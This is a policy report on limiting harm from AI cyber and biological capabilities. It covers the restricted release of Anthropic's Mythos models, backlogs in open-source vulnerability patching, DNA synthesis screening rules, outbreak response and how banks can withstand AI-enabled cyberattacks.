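| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic offered | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Founding partners and more than 40 other organisations |
| Early June | Mythos Preview | More than 150 further organisations in 15 countries |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Glasswing participants |
| 9 June | Fable 5, a version with more safeguards | Anyone |
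| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 and other models, with fewer filters | Security professionals who qualify for one of three tiers |
| 8 October | Free scans by its strongest models | Open-source projects that sign up |

The strictest phase therefore lasted about nine weeks. From 9 June, anyone could use a model of the same class unless the safeguards blocked the request. A temporary US export-control order interrupted this access later in June. Defenders lost Mythos 5 along with everyone else until the Commerce Department let Anthropic restore it to "trusted partners".

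### From a flaw to an installed patch

Finding a flaw is the first of several steps, and people still do most of the rest. A security firm reproduces the flaw, judges how serious it is, and writes a report. The software's maintainers then have to understand the problem, write a patch that doesn't break anything else, and release it. Finally, everyone who runs the software has to install the patch, often after testing it on their own systems.

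Anthropic (2026) publishes a count for most of these steps on its vulnerability disclosure dashboard. The figures cover open-source software up to 2 November.

| Step | Findings |
|---|---|
| A Claude model flags a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| A security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms that it is real | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers respond | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a patch | 629 |
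| Users install the patch | Unknown |

More than 31,000 possible flaws have not been reviewed by a security firm, and another 4,458 have been reported to maintainers but not patched. Between 22 May and 2 November, the number of patched flaws rose by 532, or a little over three a day. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to patch the flaws already reported to them.

That estimate is probably too pessimistic. Many of the reports were recent, and some describe flaws that are trivial or don't exist. Anthropic had sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without having a security firm check them first, sometimes because the maintainers asked for everything it had. When maintainers patch a serious flaw, they take about two weeks on average, according to Anthropic's May progress report. By May, some maintainers had already asked the company to send reports more slowly.

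Clearing the backlog of unvalidated findings faster can add to the backlog that maintainers face. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) describes the company as "bottlenecked on our human capacity to validate these findings". The service, OSS Scanner, avoids this limit by sending findings directly to the projects that sign up, so their maintainers have to check them. Curl's lead maintainer, Daniel Stenberg, assessed part of a batch of 45 reports from Anthropic in November. Of the 34 reports that curl had published, 19 were not vulnerabilities, six were minor and nine still awaited a verdict.

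Curl is an unusually hard case because so many people and tools have already searched it. Still, its results are far worse than those from security firms' reviews, which confirmed 94.2% of the findings they checked as real. Those reviews covered only about a sixth of all the findings, and the confirmed ones include flaws that somebody had already reported or that maintainers don't intend to fix. Severity ratings are another problem. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) cites an analysis in which Claude rated 91.5% of flaws as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%. If nearly everything is rated urgent, a busy maintainer can't tell what to fix first, so Epoch AI may have been too optimistic about the model's ability to set priorities.

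### The dispute over how many flaws were fixed

The security company VulnCheck was much harsher. Its *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixes, 15 of them since early September, and calls the result "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) adds that another 4,866 flaws had been reported to maintainers but not fixed.

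The figure of 217 counts the individual findings marked "fixed" in Anthropic's public ledger. Anthropic's total of 629 covers every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a patch, whether or not they replied, according to KIberblick, a German site that compared the two sets of figures. On that count, maintainers have patched 12% of the reported flaws rather than 4%. They have also made more progress than VulnCheck's figures suggest. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which copied its figures from the same page, shows that maintainers had patched 97 of 1,596 reported flaws, or 6%, in May.

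VulnCheck also misread the ledger's 1,654 duplicates as a sign that other people were finding and fixing the flaws first. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that describes the same flaw as another of Anthropic's own findings. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, which may explain the sharp tone, but its main complaint is sound. Most of the flaws Anthropic has reported to open-source projects remain unpatched.

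Neither count includes the flaws that partners found in their own products, which may be where Glasswing helped most. By 22 May, Anthropic's partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare had found 400 of these, along with 1,600 less serious bugs. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single version of its Firefox browser while testing Mythos Preview, more than the total marked as fixed in the ledger six months later. Palo Alto Networks published a release with over five times as many patches as usual.

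A company can fix its own code much faster than a volunteer can deal with a stranger's report, and it does not always need a restricted model to do so. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a code-scanning product for businesses, customers used it with Claude Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic has not said how many of the partners' 10,000 flaws have been patched, which makes the largest part of Glasswing's benefit the hardest to measure.

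### More flaws, more patches and more attacks

Software makers and researchers had recorded more than 100,000 vulnerabilities in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025, according to the French technology site Clubic. VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Krebs on Security reported that Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 vulnerabilities in October, more than in any earlier full year.

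Attackers exploited roughly 1,400 recorded vulnerabilities, up from fewer than 700 the year before. The total number recorded also doubled, so the share exploited stayed at about 1.4%.

VulnCheck found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 published vulnerabilities it could trace to Anthropic. At the general rate of exploitation, the number would have been about six. VulnCheck takes this as evidence that the danger was overstated. It could also mean that users installed the patches in time, which was the purpose of Glasswing, or that attackers had not yet turned to flaws published only recently. Two cases are too few to show which explanation is right.

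Attackers can study a published patch to work out what flaw it fixes, so defenders need to install it before attackers exploit that flaw. In September, attackers began exploiting a critical flaw in GitLab, a platform for storing and building software, one day after its disclosure (Arghire, 2026, *GitLab Vulnerability Exploited One Day After Disclosure*). The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, gave government agencies three days to patch it (Fadilpašić, 2026, *CISA warns hackers are exploiting this max severity GitLab flaw*). But the credit-rating company Moody's found in October that exploited vulnerabilities typically take three months to patch.

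Researchers who find a flaw usually give the maintainers a fixed period to patch it before publishing the details, and that period is shrinking too. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) cuts it from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for others, starting in January 2027. The company's reasons are that models can now help write patches and that other people are increasingly likely to find the same flaw. The second reason limits what any restriction can achieve, since withholding one model does not keep a flaw secret if another can find it.

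A shorter deadline should push maintainers to move faster, but when they miss it, attackers will get the details of the flaw before a patch exists. Anthropic allows extra time for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. It also gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that had already passed the old deadline.

### Black October

In October, a series of critical disclosures became known as "Black October". The Hacker News' *PHP2Shell* (2026) describes two flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. Both leaked before patches were ready and could let attackers run their own code on a server. Later that month, GitLab fixed a flaw in 12 years of releases that let attackers do the same without logging in (The Hacker News' *Critical GitLab Flaw (CVSS 10.0) Could Allow Unauthenticated RCE* (2026)). It was GitLab's second flaw of the month with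 the maximum severity score, and the 12 October patches did not fix it, so administrators who had just updated had to update again (eSecurity Planet's *GitLab Patches Second 10.0 RCE Flaw in October, Forcing Another Security Update* (2026)).

These events led the AI researcher Nathan Lambert to reconsider an argument about open models. A few weeks earlier, he had written that the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally published Mythos's weights in April. The open-weight model GLM-5.3 had reached a similar level, and more than a month after its release there was little public sign of extra harm.

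In *Was I wrong about open models &amp; cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by that view but is now "nervous" about it. He thinks the word "fine" understated the burden of forcing the whole industry to change how it handles software. He also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. For example, the Firefox attack that Epoch AI built with GLM-5.3 works only if the victim visits the attacker's web page.

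Urgent patching also carries risks. Between 11 and 17 November, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA), while a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the United States. The Associated Press reported that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or that the failures were linked. But the director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Organisations can take down their own systems if they install patches without enough testing, but weeks of testing give attackers more time to exploit the flaws.

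### What nobody can know without a comparison

The restriction gave some defenders a useful head start. The best example is Mozilla, which could fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public had access to a Mythos-class model. For open-source projects, the head start was too short for the amount of work. On 2 November, Anthropic counted 4,458 reported flaws without a patch. Two days later, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5. A longer restriction would have helped these projects only if they had also had more people to check reports and write patches.

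Anthropic could have provided much of what Glasswing did after a general release, including scanning open-source code, paying security firms and handing out credits. The restriction itself added time in which attackers had no access to the model. The value of that time depends on the attacks they would otherwise have carried out, which nobody can count.

Later releases are weak evidence of what would have happened if Anthropic had published Mythos in April. GPT-5.5 reached the public that month without causing a catastrophe, but it was weaker at building exploits and had safeguards. GLM-5.3's safeguards are easy to remove, but it arrived after defenders had been patching for months. A month without a catastrophe after its release does not show that publishing Mythos in April would have been safe, as Lambert first argued. Anthropic also can't treat the lack of a catastrophe as proof that withholding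 the model prevented one.

Anthropic's partners may be able to provide better evidence. More than 150 organisations joined about eight weeks after the first group, so researchers could compare how quickly similar organisations in the two groups fixed serious flaws, and how often attackers broke in during those weeks. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic did not choose the groups at random and probably admitted the most important software makers first. Partners would also have to publish when they found and fixed each flaw. Researchers could separate the effect of the model from the effect of the money spent by giving Mythos Preview and an older public model the same budget to search the same code.

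## How can society limit harm from capabilities that have spread?

Defenders can still limit harm after attackers have gained a dangerous AI capability. Bernardi and colleagues trace a causal chain from development through diffusion, use and initial harm to impact, and describe a type of measure for each of the last three stages. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, either by keeping something the attacker needs out of reach or by making punishment more likely. Defence makes an attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage from an attempt that succeeds.

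### An attack on a hospital

Suppose a criminal gang uses an AI model to break into a hospital's network and demand a ransom.

| Stage | What happens | What could prevent or limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Development | A company trains a model that can find and exploit software flaws | The company removes or limits the ability |
| Diffusion | Another company publishes an open-weight model that is about as good | Limits on release |
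| Use | The gang uses the model to plan and start an attack | Avoidance: police pursue such gangs across borders, and the hospital keeps staff contact details private |
| Initial harm | The gang gets into the network | Defence: the hospital installs patches, asks for a second proof of identity and trains staff to spot fake emails |
| Impact | The gang locks patient records, doctors cancel operations and ambulances go elsewhere | Remedy: the hospital isolates infected machines, restores its records from backups and sends urgent cases to its neighbours |

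A measure's category depends on which event counts as the initial harm. Dividing the network into segments is a remedy here because it limits what the gang can reach after breaking in, but it would be a defence if the initial harm were the loss of patient records. Bernardi and colleagues advise choosing one use, harm or impact first and working out the other stages from there.

Several modest measures can together give good protection, because an attack has to get past all of them. Suppose a hospital has a 40% chance of facing an attempted attack this year, the attempt has a 30% chance of getting in, and a break-in has a 25% chance of stopping patient care. The chance of losing patient care is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.25, or 3%. Halving each of the three probabilities reduces the overall chance to below 0.4%.

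In practice the gain may be smaller, because a gang skilled enough to get past the defences may also know how to destroy backups. Keeping backups offline makes that harder. Hospitals also depend on other organisations. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy in 2012, when New York's airports reopened fairly quickly but flights stayed delayed because staff could not get to work by road or rail. Similarly, a hospital could restore its records but still have to cancel operations because its blood supplier's systems were down.

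Exercises can reveal such dependencies before an attack does. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, recommends holding them regularly with government, companies and nonprofits, and setting up a formal way to learn from each real incident.

### Why biology is harder to defend than software

The offence–defence balance depends partly on how quickly a fix can reach everyone who needs it. A software company can send a patch to millions of machines within hours, at almost no cost per copy. Writing and installing patches often takes much longer, as the backlog after Mythos showed, but more staff and better tools can shorten those delays.

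Vaccines are much slower. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19 in January 2020, and the first Western regulators authorised a vaccine that December. Manufacturers then had to produce billions of doses, and health workers had to inject them one person at a time, while the virus continued to spread.

Software defenders can also remove weaknesses before anyone attacks. The US defence research agency DARPA is funding a project, TRACTOR, to translate old code into Rust, a programming language that prevents many common memory errors, which could eliminate a whole class of flaws. Doctors have no comparable way to make people immune to every pathogen, since most vaccines protect against only one or a few.

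Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that biology currently favours attackers and that AI may increase their advantage. One study is weak evidence, though the difference in speed supports the same conclusion. Software doesn't always favour defenders either. Hospitals, power companies and water companies have equipment that they can't easily update, so a patch that protects an office computer within a day may never reach a hospital scanner.

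### What can a novice do in a laboratory?

Making a pathogen takes practical skill as well as information, materials and equipment. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, a trial with 153 novices, tested whether AI could supply some of that skill. Most participants were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they worked on tasks that represent the steps of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. Researchers use this virus in gene therapy, and it is not known to cause disease. The organisers randomly assigned 77 people to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. The models ran without the usual safety filters.

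The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without it (6.6%). The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks in the study, most clearly on growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without it. In a later analysis that pooled the tasks, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so AI could have reduced the chance of success or more than doubled it.

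The trial was too small to settle the matter because so few people finished. Its organisers had expected success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. So although it found no significant difference, it did not show that AI doesn't help.

The age of the models is a bigger problem. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 arrived only two weeks before the study ended. The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and reagents, which hindered participants when they had to assemble DNA. Newer models probably make fewer such mistakes. But participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, so better models may help less with handling cells without contaminating them, unless they come with better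 ways of demonstrating a technique.

Practical skill may also be a weaker barrier than many experts assumed. In the trial, more than half of the people without AI learned to grow cells, a task that students usually learn from a mentor. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain a working laboratory and all the materials, which the trial provided, and join the steps into one project, which participants did not have to do. The trial's organisers warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate. Only a new trial with current models could show how much has changed.

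### Screening DNA orders

Governments can control materials more easily than skill. One form of avoidance is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which laboratories often buy from specialist companies. These companies can compare each order with known sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins and check who the customer is.

DNA synthesis screening began as a voluntary practice. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces it to the chemical synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private organisations developed screening software for DNA companies. The US government later made federal life sciences funding conditional on buying from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. But that framework relied heavily on suppliers to vouch for their own screening.

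The White House replaced it on 5 November 2026 with a stricter policy that takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains the new rules. Anyone who receives federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units that make up DNA and RNA, with software that the standards agency NIST has verified;
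- verify their customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside a laboratory. A new machine must block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

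However, the policy does not apply to privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Many suppliers may screen all their customers anyway, but a supplier with no federally funded customers has little reason to pay for screening. Two bipartisan bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, would move towards covering the whole market. NTI wants Congress to combine them into one law early in the next session, which starts in January 2027.

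Biosecurity experts have identified other gaps. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese news report on the policy, quotes Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who worries that an attacker could avoid screening by ordering short pieces of DNA from several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that many older benchtop machines are still in use and that researchers can modify DNA without synthesising it from scratch. NIST also has much to do quickly, and the government has not guaranteed funding for this work.

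Synthetic DNA suppliers and AI companies both support a broader law. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) presents an open letter signed by the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, and by leaders of American DNA suppliers. The suppliers also have a commercial reason, since a company that pays for screening competes with others that don't. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that a US law may also lead foreign companies to adopt screening to keep access to the American market.

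Even if most suppliers screen their orders, attackers can avoid screening by finding a supplier that doesn't. The funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders and customers by 2030, and 90% to recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen and each catches nine in ten dangerous orders. A buyer who chose a supplier at random would fail 72% of the time, but one who knew which suppliers did not screen would always succeed. For this reason, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, also want policies that make it hard to tell which suppliers might let an order through.

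### Detecting and slowing an outbreak

If an attacker releases a pathogen, early detection can greatly reduce the harm. When infections double every four days, for example, health authorities that notice the outbreak two weeks earlier will start their response with about one-eleventh as many infections. They can look for unusual illnesses in hospital reports and for unfamiliar genetic material in sewage, which may contain signs of a pathogen before many people seek treatment.

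Protective equipment is useful at this stage because a good mask can filter out an airborne pathogen that nobody has identified yet. Together with quarantine and contact tracing, it can slow the spread while scientists develop a vaccine. The measures don't need to stop every infection. If each infected person would otherwise infect *R* others on average, the outbreak shrinks once the measures prevent more than

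1 − 1/*R*

of those infections. That is two-thirds when *R* is 3, but 90% when *R* is 10. A very contagious pathogen therefore requires much better protection, and hospitals and essential workers need the equipment before the outbreak, when there is still time to make it.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) calls the US biosecurity system "structurally incapable of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats". *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) uses the COVID-19 pandemic as a stress test of existing monitoring and proposes continuous monitoring. It also treats attribution, or working out who released a pathogen, as a deterrent. Attribution may discourage a government that fears retaliation, but it would matter much less to someone who expects to die in the attack.

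Gronvall wants more money for vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. This is a good reason to start with them, since better hospitals would be very useful even if a government is wrong about how soon AI will help someone make a pathogen.

### Measuring resilience

A government needs some way to measure its defences to know whether they are improving. In *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025) propose collecting indicators of a society's vulnerability (the background conditions that expose it to harm), coping capacity (its ability to respond and recover immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (its ability to reduce risks over the longer term).

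| | Cyberattacks | Biological and chemical attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability | Reliance on digital services; number and severity of attacks | Population health and density; ordinary hospital capacity; presence of terrorist groups |
| Coping capacity | Incident response; security professionals; how widely organisations install patches | Emergency plans; trained responders; medical stockpiles |
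| Adaptive capacity | Training of future security staff; software designed to be secure | Screening of DNA orders; long-term preparedness planning |

Gandhi and colleagues tried the framework on Australia with public data. They found the country could improve its medical stockpiles, its screening of biological and chemical purchases, and its cybersecurity across government. They did not give Australia an overall score because they had no standard for how much resilience is enough. Some of the data were also out of date.

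Indicators can show that a country has a plan or a stockpile without showing that either will work. The Australian trial drew partly on the Global Health Security Index, which in 2019 ranked the United States as the best-prepared country. More than a million Americans then died of COVID-19. Exercises and real incidents are better tests, though a country can't run a realistic exercise for every danger.

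Bengio and colleagues conclude that current efforts to build resilience to AI are "uneven and largely untested". Plans for responding to cyberattacks are relatively mature, while tools for detecting AI-generated content are at an early stage. They find little concrete evidence on how well most measures work against AI-related harm. Much of the case for resilience therefore rests on experience from other fields. That experience is less relevant to new attacks that AI makes possible than to familiar ones it makes more common.

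Companies also affect resilience. In *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience*, Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) adapt the framework to businesses that deploy AI agents and apply it to Microsoft's public documents. They acknowledge the possible objection that talk of resilience can shift responsibility from the companies that create a risk to the people who have to live with it. In the hospital example, the hospital pays for patches and backups, not the developer that published the model.

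### Attacks that society cannot absorb

Some attacks could do so much damage that recovery plans would hardly matter. The clearest example is a very contagious and very lethal pathogen. Bernardi and colleagues themselves warn that some harm may be permanent if society fails to stop it early. For such dangers, advocates of containment can reasonably argue that preparing for the aftermath is no substitute for keeping the capability out of attackers' hands.

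But the objection is mainly about remedy, and avoidance can still work after a model has spread. A government can require DNA suppliers to screen their customers years after a model's weights become public. Physical goods are easier to track than files, because somebody has to make, sell and ship them.

These controls may weaken over time too. Benchtop synthesisers let laboratories make DNA without ordering it, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Securing Cell-Free Biomanufacturing as a Strategic National Capability* (2026) warns that enforcement is not keeping up as technical barriers rapidly fall. Regulators would have to update their rules as the equipment improves. The American policy will also need to cover private buyers and older machines before it can stop a determined attacker.

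Cyberattacks rarely depend on a physical input that can be controlled, but most are easier to recover from. A hospital can restore its records, though some patients may suffer or die in the meantime. The worst exceptions are attacks that destroy equipment, such as the transformers in a power grid. Utilities can prepare by keeping spares and making sure that no network command can push a transformer beyond its physical limits.

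## How can the financial system withstand AI-enabled attacks?

Finance is the most developed test of the resilience approach. British authorities have been building rules on banks' cyber defences since 2013, and a European Union law on the subject has applied since January 2025. Unlike most other industries, finance has supervisors who can inspect a bank, press it to fix a weakness and rehearse an attack with it, and central banks that can lend to a bank if it runs short of cash.

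Banks need this help because they share so much technology. They use the same operating systems and open-source programs, rent computers from the same few cloud companies, and send money through the same payment networks. In their IMF Note, Adrian and colleagues worry less about new kinds of attack than about the scale of attacks. With AI, attackers could find a flaw in widely used software and exploit it at many institutions before those institutions can patch it.

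Sharing a provider makes large failures more likely even if the average number of outages stays the same. Suppose each of ten banks has a 2% chance of an outage in a given week. If the outages are independent, the chance that three or more banks go down in the same week is less than 0.1%. If the outages happen only when a provider that all ten use fails, the chance that all ten go down together is 2%. Simultaneous outages are harder on customers, who can usually manage when one bank is down but not when all ten are.

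A shared failure doesn't require an attacker. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world. It cost the 500 largest American companies more than $5 billion, according to estimates cited in *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026). The paper comes from the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which watches for dangers to the EU's financial system as a whole.

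### How an attack could spread

Suppose a technology company runs payment software for a dozen banks, and attackers use an AI model to find a flaw in it.

| Step | What happens | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in a common provider | Attackers find it before the provider does | Oversight of providers; fast patching |
| Break-in | Attackers move from the provider into the banks' networks | Network segmentation; strict access rights |
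| Simultaneous outages | Several banks can no longer send payments | Tested backups; manual fallbacks |
| Missed payments | Other banks don't receive money they were expecting | A stand-in system for the most urgent payments |
| Liquidity strain | Healthy banks run short of cash | Cash reserves checked by stress tests; central-bank lending |
| Forced asset sales | Banks sell bonds in a hurry and prices fall | Central-bank lending, with the bonds as security |
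| Loss of confidence | Customers move their deposits, so more banks run short | Quick recovery; clear public information |

The IMF's May 2026 blog post *Financial Stability Risks Mount as Artificial Intelligence Fuels Cyberattacks* warns that an attack on several institutions could have most of these effects.

The technical problem becomes a financial one when payments stop arriving. Banks use each day's incoming payments to cover their outgoing ones. Suppose a bank expects to receive £10 billion today and to pay out the same amount, and keeps £2 billion in cash. If 30% of the incoming payments fail, the bank is missing £3 billion. After using its cash, it is still £1 billion short, even though nobody has attacked it and its assets far exceed its debts.

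The bank can raise the £1 billion by selling bonds. But if many banks do this at once and prices fall by 5%, it loses about £50 million on the bonds it sells. If it holds another £40 billion of similar bonds, their market value falls by £2 billion, which is twice the original shortage. Other investors who own these bonds lose money too, and some may have to sell in turn.

No cyberattack is known to have gone through the whole sequence. Most cyber incidents in finance have affected one institution at a time, according to the ESRB. However, accidents have shown the early steps are realistic. Adrian and colleagues cite technical failures in the main payment systems for large transfers in Britain in 2023 and the euro area in February 2025, which spilled over into important markets.

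The ESRB also describes a hypothetical attack in which a hostile state uses an advanced model to break into the systems that process payments and complete trades, disrupts them all at once, and spreads false stories to frighten the public. The state then leaks the model to criminals, who join the attack. The ESRB assumes that the backup arrangements fail, so the scenario illustrates the danger without showing how likely it is.

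### Limiting a break-in

Attackers now move too quickly for a bank to rely on people to stop them. CrowdStrike measures the average time an intruder takes to get from the first machine to others on the same network. Adrian and colleagues report that this time fell by 65% to 29 minutes in 2025, which implies about 83 minutes the year before. A security team that needs an hour to investigate an alarm used to have a chance of containing the intruder, but now will usually be too late.

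Dividing a network into segments gives defenders more time, because an intruder who gets into the email system still has to break into the payment system. The barriers slow the intruder even if nobody has noticed the attack.

Strict access rights limit what an intruder can do with a stolen account. Each employee and program gets only the access needed for its work, so an account for updating customers' addresses can't send payments. These limits matter because most of the intrusions that CrowdStrike detected involved no malicious software. The intruders used accounts and connections that their victims had already approved, so antivirus programs would probably miss these intrusions.

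Banks also have to patch faster, but rushed patches can cause outages. Suppose attackers need six hours to turn a published patch into a working attack, and a bank needs two days to test the patch. Completing the tests gives attackers 42 hours to use the flaw, but skipping them may crash the bank's payment system. Segmentation and strict access rights are especially useful during those 42 hours because they limit the damage from the unpatched flaw.

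### Restoring service

A backup is useful only if the bank can restore its systems from it in time, so banks have to practise restoring them. If attackers have been inside the network for weeks, the latest backup could contain their software. A "bare metal" rebuild deals with this by starting from empty machines. The bank reinstalls its programs in an isolated environment, checks its data and only then reconnects to other banks.

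Some payments can't wait for a rebuild. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) raises the possibility of a stand-in facility, which would provide a minimum level of service while the main system is down. As of July 2026, the Bank was still considering whether to expect stand-in facilities or bare metal rebuilds for the most important systems.

Manual fallbacks are simpler. Staff at two banks can confirm a few very large transfers by phone and keep written records until their systems return, but they can't process millions of card payments this way. Manual work is therefore most useful for transfers between banks, where a handful of payments may determine whether another bank runs short of funds.

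### Overseeing shared providers

A bank can take all these precautions and still lose its payment service because a supplier failed. This is the main danger in one of three Bank of England scenarios, in which large banks defend themselves well but an attack on a smaller supplier or a telecoms company disrupts many of them at once.

In the best scenario, defenders fix flaws faster than attackers can exploit them, and the main problem is the strain of constant patching. In the worst, known flaws pile up, banks install untested patches in an emergency, and suppliers can't help all their customers at once. The best scenario depends partly on dangerous capabilities not spreading rapidly to attackers. That has looked less likely since November, when Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which is comparable to the restricted Mythos 5.

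Adrian and colleagues want regulators to find out which providers many banks depend on, how easily the banks could switch, and whether each provider could recover from an attack. A single bank can't do this because it doesn't know what its competitors use. It also has little influence over a large cloud company.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires financial firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers. Regulators can combine the registers to see where many firms rely on the same supplier. But the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) warns that the registers may miss the suppliers' own suppliers and the underlying open-source programs, and that some institutions don't have to keep one.

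Britain has a separate regime for critical third parties, the technology companies and other suppliers that the Treasury designates because finance depends on them so heavily. Andrew Bailey, governor of the Bank of England, told the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee on 9 July that he expected designations within days (*Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, 2026). He noted that some important suppliers might not meet the threshold, so banks would still have to check those themselves.

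### Preventing a shortage of cash

An ordinary bank stress test measures whether a bank could survive a recession or a market crash, while a cyber stress test measures whether it could restore its services after an attack. Adrian and colleagues recommend combining the two, because an outage can cause a cash shortage that continues after services are restored. The exercise should involve several banks and a provider they share, and include the effects of missed payments and hurried asset sales.

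In the earlier example, a test of the bank's own computers would find nothing wrong, but a combined test would show that the bank runs £1 billion short when other banks fail to pay. The bank could then keep more cash, or arrange in advance which bonds it would give the central bank as security for a loan.

Such a loan can stop the sequence before the forced sales begin. If the central bank lends £1 billion for a few days, the healthy bank can make its payments and keep its bonds. It repays the loan when the late payments arrive.

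Lending is less useful to the banks whose systems have failed. A loan won't restore a bank's ability to send payments, and a bank that has lost its records may also struggle to show which bonds it owns. The central bank's own systems could fail too, as the outages in 2023 and 2025 showed. Adrian and colleagues advise central banks to allow for cyber risk in their emergency lending plans, but they don't explain how lending would work during a long outage.

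### Why regulators want more than containment

The IMF blog acknowledges that limited access to advanced models protected banks for a while, as did the specialised software many of them use, because attackers find closed programs harder to study than open-source ones. The blog predicts that both protections will weaken quickly and concludes that "temporary containment is unlikely to substitute for durable defenses".

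The Note that followed in June makes seven recommendations, of which four mainly concern safeguards within finance:

- Regulators should look for flaws and providers that could affect many institutions at once, as well as weaknesses in individual banks.
- They should oversee cloud and AI companies more closely.
- Their exercises should cover both the technical and the financial effects of an attack.
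- Banks and supervisors should have enough money and specialist staff for testing, response and recovery.

The others deal with incident reporting, cooperation with other industries such as energy, and international coordination, which matters especially for poorer countries with fewer resources for defense.

Other regulators also want both approaches. In his July letter, Bailey calls some restriction on access an important part of managing the risk. In August he wrote to G20 finance ministers and central bank governors as chair of the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally. He asked authorities to support the safe release of models, and asked financial institutions to improve their ability to recover (FSB, 2026). The letter also recommends being able to rebuild from bare metal, in a passage quoted in *Financial Stability Board Sounds the Alarm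 Over Frontier AI Risks* (Muncaster, 2026).

This division of work is sensible because governments can influence when a company releases a model, but banks have to be ready whatever governments decide.

The ESRB's *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) predicts that attackers will eventually get models comparable to the restricted ones through leaks, theft, their own research or open release. It also says that European defenders had too little access to the restricted models. Early access went mainly to American institutions. Anthropic later gave access to some institutions in the EU, but not in every member state, and temporary American export controls cut off access again in June. A restriction that excludes European banks gives them less time to prepare, even if it also delays attackers.

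### Rules and advice

Most of the statements that regulators issued in 2026 create no new legal duties.

| Source | Force | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | Binding EU law | Managing technology risks, registering suppliers, putting set terms in their contracts and testing defences |
| European Central Bank letter, July | A supervisor's demand, based on DORA | Action plans from the largest banks by 31 October 2026 |
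| ESRB warning, June | A general warning | Better protection of payment and settlement systems |
| Bank of England report, July | Advice alongside existing British rules | Faster patching, stronger recovery and closer checks on suppliers |
| Adrian and colleagues, June | Advice to national authorities | Stronger oversight, exercises and resources |
| FSB chair's letter, August | Advice to G20 authorities and financial firms | Safe release of models and better recovery |

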